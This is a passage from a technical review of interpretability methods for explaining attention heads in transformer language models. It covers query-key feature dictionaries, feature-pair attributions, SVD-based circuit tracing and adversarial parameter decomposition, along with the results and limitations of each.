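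They also found that, for induction, about 1,000 features accounted for nearly all of the computation, almost regardless of the variant and the total number of features. When they trained on single heads, the remaining features were usually dead or almost never active. In the multi-head version, unless they restricted the signs of the head weights, many of the remaining features were active, but half added to the scores and half subtracted from them, so they cancelled out and had no net effect on the error.

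The cancellation is odd because the training penalises feature activity, so features with no net effect should disappear. Adding more features also didn't improve the fit at the same L0, whereas it would in an autoencoder. Jermyn and colleagues considered whether a flaw in their training setup was responsible, but thought it more likely that a reasonable number of rank-one features can't reproduce how attention patterns form. They therefore turned to higher-rank features, for which they report no results.

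The choice of error measure could be part of the explanation. If a head puts all its attention on one token and the dictionary misses it, the squared error is at least 1. If the head spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens, replacing the pattern with zeros gives an error of 0.01. Training on squared error therefore favours sharply focused behaviour, such as induction. The KL divergence doesn't have this particular bias, so comparing the two here would be informative.

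The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and often did something more abstract than repeat a token. Different features handled surnames, syllables in words that start with C or K, and words for directions such as north.

### How many dimensions does a reason need?

The 1,000 induction features may be pieces of a few larger units, because a rank-one feature can match only one token or one kind of token. He et al. raise the same possibility for Lorsa, where an induction unit may have to match many different "previous token is X" features.

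*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) measures the rank of a property, which is the number of directions that carry a match in that property between query and key. The researcher must choose the property in advance. The method averages the outer product of query and key over pairs that match in the property, subtracts the same average for pairs that don't match, and uses the difference to find the directions.

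In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, categories such as fruits and animals each had rank one. Ranks were higher for prompts that put objects in labelled boxes and asked where one of them was. Matching objects by order of appearance usually took two or three directions, and matching them by identity usually took nine or ten. To check that these directions matter, Lee and colleagues swapped the corresponding parts of two keys. Swapping either order or identity moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had almost no effect.

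So some reasons for attending are rank one, but others have higher rank. One ten-dimensional unit for identity could cover many objects, while a rank-one dictionary might need a separate feature for each. This fits the team's suspicion that rank-one features are too small, though it doesn't show that a higher-rank dictionary would learn the right units. Lee and colleagues' method doesn't solve that problem, because it finds only properties a researcher already has in mind, and they leave decomposition without such guidance to future work.

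They also trained single heads on a task with two hidden variables. A head with enough dimensions for both variables kept them separate and split each into independent parts. In a head with too few, parts of one variable in the query interacted with parts of the other in the key. Linear algebra can diagonalise any head, but the terms for this one would mix the two variables, so a diagonal form need not consist of interpretable features.

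Some evidence points to smaller units. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that in heads from Pythia's indirect-object circuit, a few of the QK matrix's singular vectors account for more of the attention as training proceeds. In a toy model, this sparsity appeared only when a relevant pair of features was present. A head could therefore need many dimensions across all texts but only a few for any one pair of tokens.

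A head may also need fewer features than the residual stream contains. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps select the right option in multiple-choice questions. In the residual stream, the feature for "correct answer" is nearly at right angles to features that mark relevant content in other contexts, but the head's key weights map them close together. If a head treats several features as one, a dictionary for its keys can be smaller than one for the residual stream, as Wynroe and Sharkey's was. Wynroe and Sharkey still suspect that some heads need features of rank greater than one. They think features of rank two to six might be enough for most behaviours, but they don't rule out behaviours that need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

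### What feature pairs can show about shared computations

Feature pairs can separate some computations that a mix of attention patterns can't, such as the third trigram in the toy two-head layer, which a multi-token transcoder can't isolate. In Wynroe and Sharkey's array, "destination 3 with source A" would be a separate pair with an entry for each head. In the multi-head version of QK diagonalization, it could be one feature with equal weights on both heads.

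The array would show that both heads attend to A from destination 3, and why, but not that their outputs for X and Y cancel while their outputs for Z add up. Detecting this requires knowing what each head writes, which neither method covers.

Wynroe and Sharkey say that knowing which pairs are shared by several heads is "far from sufficient" for deciding whether heads carry out a computation together. They don't count the shared pairs, so their results don't show how common such overlap is. Jermyn and colleagues don't describe how their induction features were spread over heads. The cancelling features also make the head weights harder to use, because a feature can have large weights on several heads while another feature undoes its effect on all of them. A researcher would have to remove such features together to see whether they matter.

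Wynroe and Sharkey expected the OV circuit to be easier to decompose because it involves no pairs and no softmax. In the discussion of their post, one of them thought joining the QK and OV decompositions would be the difficult part. Jermyn and colleagues similarly planned to combine an explanation of attention patterns with multi-token transcoders.

The pair of features for names shows why the join matters. It is the strongest pair for both heads 10.0 and 10.7, so the two heads seem to attend to names for the same reason. But head 10.0 raises the logit of the name it attends to, and head 10.7 lowers it. This is compatible with Chughtai and colleagues' suggestion that name movers and negative name movers form one unit, but two separate units that happen to attend to the same thing would give the same result.

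## Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

A dictionary for queries and keys can explain where a head attends, but not whether that attention mattered for the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to connect the two by adding feature pairs to attribution graphs. Ge and colleagues had already used feature pairs to explain selected attention patterns, but the newer method also identifies which heads need explaining. Two other groups look for a few important directions in a head's queries and keys instead of using a learned dictionary.

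### From a graph edge to a feature pair

Heads compute their scores from the residual stream, so the dictionary has to describe it. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream at every layer, which also avoided the errors that had built up with multi-token transcoders and attention output SAEs. Each edge of the graph connects neighbouring layers, so it can't pass through a chain of heads.

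The dictionary writes the residual vector at position $t$ as

$$x_t = \sum_i f_i(t)\, d_i + b + e_t$$

where $b$ is a constant bias and $e_t$ is whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Multiplying two such sums through a head's QK matrix splits the score into feature pairs, as in the previous section, plus terms that involve the biases and errors. With 20 active features on each side, these extra terms raise the total from 400 to 484. Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and read the largest.

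Several pairs of features can contribute independently to an attention score. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", a query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary". Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also interact with each other. The query feature in each pair interacts only weakly with the key feature in the other, so at least two separate interactions lead the head to attend to "Sue".

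To find the heads worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues split each edge by head. For an edge from feature $p$ at position $s$ to feature $q$ at position $t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$L^h = f_p(s)\, f_q(t)\, A^h_{t,s}\, \big(d_q^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_p\big)$$

The loadings add up to the part of the edge that goes through attention. A researcher can pick an edge that matters for the answer, find the heads with the largest loadings, and examine the feature pairs that contribute to their attention scores.

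### Checking whether a banana is yellow

The case study on checking statements shows why both steps are useful. When asked for a yes or no answer to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku says "Yes", and it says "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the method they had expected, in which the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated colour.

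Tracing back from "Yes" led to "correct answer" features and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. Tracing back from "No" led to features for false statements about equalities and then to a feature for discordant statements. Both paths led back to the "banana" token, where the input features were mostly generic noun features and some banana features. These features varied a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers.

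The heads that carried the edges did differ. One group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, carried the edge in the yellow case, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it in the red case. The feature pairs explain why:

| Query feature | Key feature | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises them | Lowers them |
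| Red | Banana | Lowers them | Raises them |

If the colour fits, the concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana", and their OV circuits turn the information there into the feature for plausible properties. If it doesn't fit, the discordance heads attend to "banana" and write the feature for discordant statements. Later features turn the result into "Yes" or "No".

Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by changing only the query-side input to the two groups of heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The attention and the output both changed in the predicted direction, which is strong evidence that the pairs affect the answer, at least on this prompt.

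The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacts with a key feature for "5". This raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers those of the discordance heads. Replacing "5" with "6" reverses both effects. Here too, there was no clear evidence that the model first computed the sum.

### When several heads carry the same edge

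Head loadings are easy to combine because they are contributions to one sum, so two heads with loadings of 6 and 3 on an edge together contribute 9. Explanations of why the heads attend are harder to combine because each head has its own list of feature pairs, and the attention scores those pairs produce pass through a softmax before they affect the loading.

Suppose each of the two heads chooses between the source token and one rival token. In both heads, the same feature pair adds 2 to the source token's score. But the first head prefers the source by 6 in total, and the second by only 1:

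| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Loading on the edge | 6 | 3 |
| Attention to the source | 99.8% | 73.1% |
| Attention without the feature pair | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| Loading without the feature pair | 5.9 | 1.1 |

The pair matters much more in the second head, even though that head carries less of the edge and the pair adds the same amount to both scores. Adding the two lists, with or without weighting them by loading, would not show this difference. To combine the heads properly, one has to remove the pair from all of them at once and recompute their attention patterns.

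Kamath and colleagues give no formula for combining the lists. They look for pairs that recur among the heads with high loadings, then intervene on those heads together. For example, when a text has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". They weakened the features at "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle, but only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

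This took roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that without freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stop, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. A backup head may have a small loading in the original run, so a graph of that run would not show its importance.

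For the yellow-banana prompt, they found that scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could flip the answer, and that combining several heads strengthened the effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. They suggest that different concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement, all of which have to fit, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. If so, the heads divide the work between them, but the study didn't identify what each one checks. Because they scaled the heads' outputs, the result also doesn't show that one head at its normal strength is enough to determine the answer.

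Head loadings can also hide a shared computation when the heads' contributions to an output cancel. In the toy layer with three trigrams and two heads, this happens for output X at the third destination. The edge to X would therefore have a total strength of zero and drop out of any graph that keeps only strong edges. A reader would see that both heads support Z, but not that each also stops the other from producing the wrong answer.

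### Too many pairs and compounding errors

A complete table of feature pairs would be too large to read. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 using a dictionary of about 16,000 features, which gives about 256 million possible query-key pairs for each head. The dictionary that Luger and colleagues use for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 10 million features, or 100 trillion possible pairs. Analyzing one prompt at a time avoids most of these pairs because few features are active, but the resulting list applies only to that prompt.

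Reconstruction errors also affect scores more than single vectors, because a score multiplies two imperfect reconstructions. Suppose a head reads a strength of 10 along one direction on both the query and key sides, and the features account for 8 on each side. The full score is 100, but the feature pairs explain only 64. Terms that combine a feature with an error contribute another 32, and the product of the two errors contributes 4.

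Errors also affect the graph itself. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, Kamath and colleagues could explain why heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features, but they could not fully trace how the model determines which answer is correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Even an exact list of feature pairs explains only a single attention score, while the attention pattern also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for those tokens too, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find which terms matter when the scores are compared.

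### Finding the directions for a chosen property

Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) don't need a dictionary because the researcher chooses the property. Their contrastive covariance measures the property's rank and finds the query and key directions that carry the property.

The derivation assumes two independent hidden variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with an average of zero. Leaving out noise, the query and key are

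$$q = W_Q(B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2), \qquad k = W_K(C_1 z_1' + C_2 z_2')$$

where the matrices $B$ and $C$ determine how the residual stream represents the variables on each side. For a matching key, $k_+$, $z_1'$ equals $z_1$. For a non-matching key, $k_-$, it differs. In both cases, $z_2'$ is the same random value.

The average of $q k^\top$ has a part for each combination of a query variable and a key variable. Parts that mix $z_1$ and $z_2$ average to zero because the variables are independent. The part for $z_2$ alone is the same for matching and non-matching keys, so it disappears when one average is subtracted from the other. What remains depends only on $z_1$:

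$$\Delta_1 = \mathbb{E}[q k_+^\top] - \mathbb{E}[q k_-^\top] = W_Q B_1 \big(\mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z_1 z_1'^\top]\big) C_1^\top W_K^\top$$

In the second expectation, $z_1'$ is the non-matching value. For example, suppose each variable is +1 or −1, and the head puts $z_1$ in the first coordinate of its queries and keys and $z_2$ in the second. The top-left entry of the average is 1 for matching keys and −1 for non-matching keys. The difference between the two averages is 2 in that entry and zero everywhere else, which shows that the head compares $z_1$ in the first coordinate.

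For larger matrices, Lee and colleagues use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. Each part pairs a query direction with a key direction. They estimate the rank of the property by counting the parts needed to account for 99% of the sum of squared entries in $\Delta_1$.

The tests used single heads trained to find one of 16 items, with a selector that shared both hidden variables with the correct item. The method recovered the correct ranks when the head had enough dimensions for both variables, but not when the variables had to share dimensions. With enough dimensions, swapping the recovered parts for both variables between the correct item's key and another item's key moved all of the attention to the other item.

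In language models, the prompts have to isolate the property. For the box task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts with nine object-box pairs each. To isolate order, they always asked about the same object but shuffled its position. To isolate identity, they made a copy of each prompt that asked about a different object.

The method can then split each score into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder. In one example, identity contributed more than order, possibly because it uses more dimensions. The order part also wrongly favoured one box and the identity part another, which would be hard to notice from the attention pattern. Because the method splits only the query, it leaves one remainder instead of errors on both the query and the key. If the order and identity directions overlap, the overlap counts towards order because the method removes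 the order part first.

This gives a clearer account of a known property than a long list of small feature pairs, but it can leave a substantial remainder. When Lee and colleagues exchanged the directions for five categories, such as fruits and animals, between keys, much, but not all, of the attention moved. They also study each head separately. Nine heads met their threshold for attending to the correct box, but the method doesn't determine whether each head does part of the computation or they duplicate it.

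### Taking the directions from the head's weights

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, don't choose a property in advance. They apply the SVD to the head's QK matrix itself, which splits every score exactly:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad z_{t,s} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top x_t)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Each query direction $u_k$ interacts with only one key direction $v_k$, so there are no cross terms. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 terms per score, far fewer than the number of possible feature pairs.

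Most of these terms matter little on a given prompt. Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. For example, if the terms are 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the last four sum to zero, so only 5 and 3 remain. On indirect-object prompts, this usually left 20 terms or fewer, often two or three. The rule keeps only positive terms, so it can't show what reduces a head's attention to a token.

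Biases and rotary position embeddings complicate the formula. In 2024, Franco and Crovella handled biases by adding a 1 to the end of every residual vector and enlarging the QK matrix to match. Rotary embeddings would require a different matrix for every distance between tokens. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this by moving both effects into the token vectors. A companion note, *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, explains the construction. In this report's notation, a query bias $b_Q$ becomes an offset $c_Q$, and the rotation $R_t$ for position $t$ becomes a matrix $M_t$:

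$$c_Q = W_Q^{+} b_Q, \qquad M_t = W_Q^{+} R_t W_Q$$

Here $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which maps a query back to a residual vector that would produce it. Applying $W_Q$ to $c_Q$ gives the bias, and applying it to $M_t x_t$ gives the rotated query. The keys work the same way, so each head keeps one QK matrix and one set of directions. This requires well-behaved query and key matrices, which GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B had. But with rotary embeddings, the same residual vector can have different strengths along those directions at different positions.

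### Tracing the signals back to earlier heads

Singular vectors also help trace a head's attention back to earlier components. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) looked for low-dimensional features that earlier components write and that make a later head attend to a token. The 2026 method, ACC++, makes the search more precise by treating each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a separate candidate signal.

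For each token pair that a head attends to, ACC++ estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight. It then removes the strongest signals one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for the heads that supplied the signals produces a circuit for the prompt. Unlike a list of feature pairs, this method accounts for competition between tokens.

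The circuits are much smaller than those from the 2025 method. For the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used one singular direction. Franco and colleagues then asked a language model to describe the signals and test the descriptions on other text. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals were interpretable according to a statistical test against random text, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description that passes this test works better than chance on the relevant examples, but it may be incomplete.

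In a GPT-2 small circuit for the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write the same signal at "Kelly", automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to". These signals help name mover head 9.9 attend from "to" to "Kelly" and move the name to the output.

ACC++ is well suited to finding redundant suppliers like these, which single ablations can miss, because it keeps removing signals until the attention drops. But it explains each receiving head separately. Different name movers have different QK matrices and therefore different singular directions, so their signals have no common labels. SAE features provide them, because all heads in a layer read from the same dictionary.

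ACC++ also leaves part of the explanation open because it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. It sets its threshold by a rule of thumb.

### From one prompt to a general rule

The same head can also attend for different reasons on similar prompts. When the indirect object comes first in the sentence, it can't be the second item in a pair, and Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 relies on more generic signals about repeated or parallel structure. Across many prompts, the circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M grouped by the wording of the sentence. A circuit found on one prompt can therefore be correct for that prompt but misleading about the task as a whole.

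Conversely, different feature pairs can belong to one general behaviour. Luger and colleagues revisited the Haiku head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. It also helps with sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue. Each context activates a separate set of features, but in every case the key features mark some content as relevant and the query features indicate that the model is about to produce such content. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour but don't have a description precise enough to test.

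A feature pair helped explain why another Haiku head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently unrelated "a". The strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key, which an earlier head had written at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city. The head therefore seems to avoid matches between a place and its own country, but this rule does not explain many of the examples on which the head is active.

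## A contrasting case: decomposing the attention weights

Franco and Crovella's singular directions come from the weights, and each head has its own QK matrix and so its own set of directions. Parameter decomposition also works on the weights, but it can split the query or key weights of all the heads in a layer together. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied a new version of parameter decomposition to a small language model. They found query and key parts that act in several heads at once and traced three attention behaviours to pairs of these parts.

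### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

The approach began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which proposed three requirements. The parts should add up to the network's weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each part should be simple. Every part in that first method was as large as the whole network, which took too much memory for anything but toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to parts of rank one. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps this form:

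$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Part $c$ reads the input along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

Any matrix has many decompositions of this kind, so the method needs a way to choose one. VPD looks for parts that the model can do without on most inputs. A second network reads the model's activations and gives every part a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. A part with importance 1 has to stay. If the importance is 0, removing the part fully or partly should leave the output about the same. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a mask

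$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

and compares the masked model's output with the original output. The mask is always 1 for a part with importance 1, but can take any value from 0 to 1 for a part with importance 0. One penalty lowers the importance values. Another weighs more heavily on parts that the model needs often, which helps to separate unrelated jobs that would otherwise fit into a single rank-one part.

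The second network's listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It doesn't contribute to the model's output, but readers of the decomposition need it to know which parts matter where.

### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Suppose two parts add 3 and −3 to a logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded parts together would count both as unneeded. Both are important under VPD because removing only one shifts the logit by 3. Attention heads can cancel in the same way, as in the toy models where one head stores a lookup table and another corrects it.

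Trying every combination of removals is infeasible, so the stochastic version of the method samples the values $r_c$ at random. However, random samples rarely come close to the worst case. For example, 100 parts might have importance 0, with half adding 0.1 to a logit and half subtracting 0.1. Random values of $r_c$ typically shift the logit by about 0.3, but keeping the positive parts and removing the negative ones shifts it by 5. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of $r_c$ to damage the output as much as possible.

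The same example shows why complete robustness would be too strict a demand. The 100 small contributions could be noise from circuits that the model isn't using on this input, and an adversary that can tune its masks to each text will always be able to make the noise add up. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same mask values for all texts in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

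The adversary makes a big difference. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for a small set of parts that predicts "her" with all the others removed, and found six that raised the probability to 0.895. Some of the six form a plausible pathway, in which attention in the last layer moves the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost". But when an adversary could bring back any mixture of the removed parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443.

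So the six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of what the model does to produce it, including whatever suppresses competing predictions. Wang and colleagues had found a similar problem with the indirect-object circuit, which matched the whole model well until a greedy search found heads whose removal from both made their results differ.

### How query and key parts produce a score

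For attention, the useful property is that a part can cover all the heads at once. The query matrices of a layer's heads form one large matrix when stacked. A rank-one part of this matrix has a single reading direction, $v^Q_i$, but its writing vector has a separate block for each head, $u^{Q,h}_i$. The same holds for keys. Leaving out the remainders, normalisation and scaling, the score in head $h$ is

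$$z^h_{t,s} = \sum_i \sum_j (v^Q_i \cdot x_t)\; S^h_{ij}(t-s)\; (v^K_j \cdot x_s), \qquad S^h_{ij}(\tau) = (u^{Q,h}_i)^\top R_\tau\, u^{K,h}_j$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for two tokens at distance $\tau$. The readings from the two tokens are the same in every head. Only the strength $S^h_{ij}$ depends on the head, and it also depends on the distance.

Suppose a query part reads 2 from the current token and a key part reads 3 from the previous one. If the strength at distance one is 1.5 in one head and 0.5 in another, the pair adds 9 to the first head's score and 3 to the second's.

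This looks much like the sum over feature pairs that Wynroe and Sharkey used, which also has one strength per pair and head. But here $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the model's actual residual vectors, so the activations have no reconstruction error. If one includes the remainders, the terms add up to the true score.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model themselves. It has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were live, meaning that their average importance was more than negligible. The model needed 205 of them per token position on average. The attention study concentrates on layer 1, the second layer, which has the following live parts:

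| Matrix | Live parts |
|---|---|
| Query | 15 |
| Key | 48 |
| Value | 226 |
| Output | 97 |

That leaves 720 possible query-key pairs, few enough to plot them all. Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries had 5.76 million pairs per layer before masking, although for a different model. But layer 1 is also a favourable choice, because it has only 848 live parts, counting its MLP, while the other layers have between 1,943 and 3,709.

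Many of the parts have a recognisable role. One key part responds to "it", another mostly to punctuation and words that separate pieces of text, and one query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. None of the query or key parts lies entirely within one head. Bushnaq and colleagues rightly call this only "weak evidence" for computations across heads. Parts span all the heads by default, and the training penalties depend on the number of parts, not on how many heads each part covers. If two heads read the same direction at the same positions for different purposes, using one part for both incurs a smaller penalty than using two.

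Stronger evidence has to come from what the parts do. Bushnaq and colleagues worked through three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Query part | Key part | Heads involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to recent tokens | 316 | 329 | Most heads, especially 1.1 |
| Attending to syntax boundaries | 316 | 119 | Almost all, at different distances |
| Linking "is" to "it" or "there" | 308 | 218 and 485 | Mainly 1.3, to a lesser extent 1.5 |

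### Attending to the previous token

Head 1.1, the layer's obvious previous-token head, puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token. Query part 316 and key part 329 have the largest query and key weights in head 1.1, but they also have substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, their interaction is strongest for neighbouring tokens and weak or negative for distant ones.

To test whether the parts cause the behaviour, Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query parts one at a time and measured average attention by distance. Removing part 316 cut attention to recent tokens sharply in every head where it had been strong. Removing any other query part made no visible difference. Removing part 316 also removes its interactions with other key parts, so this test doesn't isolate its interaction with key part 329. However, removing only that interaction on individual prompts had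 the same effect.

This is good causal evidence that one pair of parts drives the behaviour in many heads. It is harder to say whether the heads are doing one computation together, because the two parts are active nearly everywhere. The query part is needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. If their readings are also roughly constant, the pair just adds a number that depends on the head and the distance. Each head has its own block in both parts, so each can favour different distances. One pair could therefore contain six unrelated distance patterns, as long as all six heads read the same constant signal, and removing the query part would remove all six together.

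The information the heads move could help settle the question. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the heads' OV circuits overlap in the directions they read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. The measure is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for separate ones. Random matrices of this size score about 0.14 without the weighting, and the researchers simulated a baseline for the weighted version. The overlap was close to chance or slightly lower for the reading directions, and close to chance or slightly higher for the writing directions.

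Bushnaq and colleagues see this as a weak sign that the heads carry different information from the same token. Using several heads could increase capacity, since one head can move only 128 dimensions, while the six together have 768, as many as the residual stream. But unrelated heads would also be expected to overlap at close to the chance level, so this measurement can't show whether the heads split a computation between them or operate independently.

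### Attending to syntax boundaries

Query part 316 also interacts with key part 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". The model needs this key part on 16% of tokens, so this behaviour is more selective than the first. The interaction tends to be strongest at longer distances, but the range differs between heads. Head 1.4 attends to boundary tokens many tokens back, while heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to those a few tokens back. Head 1.2 attends only mildly to very recent boundaries. Head 1.1 mainly attends more to the current token when it is a boundary.

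This arrangement of one boundary detector and several heads covering different ranges could be useful. The heads again read from fairly different subspaces, but the subspaces they write to are somewhat more similar than those of random matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues support this case with interaction strengths and their contributions to attention on example texts, but they report no ablation of key part 119 like the one for query part 316.

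A separate circuit gives some evidence that the behaviour matters for prediction. After "< u , v", the model should close the angle bracket, and it assigns this a probability of 0.547. The circuit for this prediction contains query part 316 at "v" and both key parts, 329 and 119, at the opening bracket. Removing the circuit's layer 1 attention output at "v" lowered the probability to 0.015. The prediction therefore depends on information that layer 1 attention moves, but the ablation doesn't separate the effects of the boundary pair and the previous-token pair.

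The same circuit also shows how parts can connect across layers. Some of the information that reaches "v" in layer 1 activates a more specific query in layer 2, which matches keys for opening brackets and similar symbols. Without the layer 2 attention output, the model still predicts some kind of closing bracket, but not specifically an angle bracket.

### "It is" and "there is"

The third behaviour is the most specific. Query part 308 has a strong reading on many linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but removing it usually makes a difference only when a word like "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. For example, the part has a strong reading on "was" in "he was", but removing it there usually makes no difference.

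This is because key part 218 responds to "it", while key part 485 responds most strongly to "there" and also to "here" and "it". If none of these words appears among the earlier tokens, the query part has no key part to interact with strongly and hardly affects the attention pattern. When one does appear, the head attends from the verb back to that word, which helps prediction because different text tends to follow "it is" and "he is". A list of the texts that activate the query part would be misleading, since it would include many verbs for which the part has no important effect.

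The detector is also rather crude, as it often attends from a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key parts overlap in what they detect, and the model tends to need the same four value parts alongside both. It needs a fifth value part only alongside part 485.

This is the clearest of the three behaviours and also the least distributed. The interaction is strongest in head 1.3, weaker in head 1.5 and negligible elsewhere. Someone who studied head 1.3 alone could probably have found this behaviour. The other two behaviours cover most of the layer, and both depend on a query part that is active almost everywhere. None of the cases quite meets Luger and colleagues' standard for a confirmed example of attention head superposition.

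### How reliable are the parts?

VPD keeps much of the model's performance, but far from all of it. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Using all the parts without the remainders gives 2.72. Using only the parts with an importance above zero gives 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

The decomposition also isn't as robust as the method intends. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary more and more steps to find damaging masks and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions:

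| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a substantially better result is possible, though they don't want robustness against an unlimited adversary.

Repeating the decomposition with another random seed gives only partly similar parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each vector to its closest counterpart in another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.52 for reading vectors and 0.48 for writing vectors, compared with about 0.13 before training. Whole rank-one parts averaged 0.28. Transcoders with the usual training objective were more consistent, at 0.81 for ordinary ones and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. Bushnaq and colleagues reasonably doubt that a network must have one correct set of parts, but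 a claim that one pair carries out a behaviour across heads would be more convincing if the same pair appeared in every run.

VPD keeps its number of live parts more stable than the dictionaries in earlier sections do. When the number of available parts rose eightfold, from half to four times the original number, the number of live parts stayed roughly constant at 6,500 to 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their extra features. The requirement about removals explains this, because if VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies for different texts, the masks would partly switch on the wrong copies and spoil the output.

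Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, which replaced only the MLP layers. They didn't run any method designed for attention, such as an attention output SAE, a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa or a query-key dictionary, on the same model. Their view that activation-based methods have not been satisfactory for attention computations spread over several heads therefore rests on earlier work.

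On MLP layers, VPD lost less performance than transcoders at the same sparsity when both used their usual training objectives. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as they had trained VPD. VPD's remaining advantage was stability. Its loss increased by about 0.32 to 0.42 whether they replaced one MLP layer or all four, and whether or not later layers received the errors of earlier ones. The best transcoders increased the loss by only 0.18 under the conditions they were trained in, but those trained on clean inputs increased it by about 3 when they received errors from earlier layers.

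### Tests on other models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, had already tried the stochastic version on a toy transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A special token appears somewhere in a random sequence and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. This task requires an induction head, so they largely knew what the decomposition should find.

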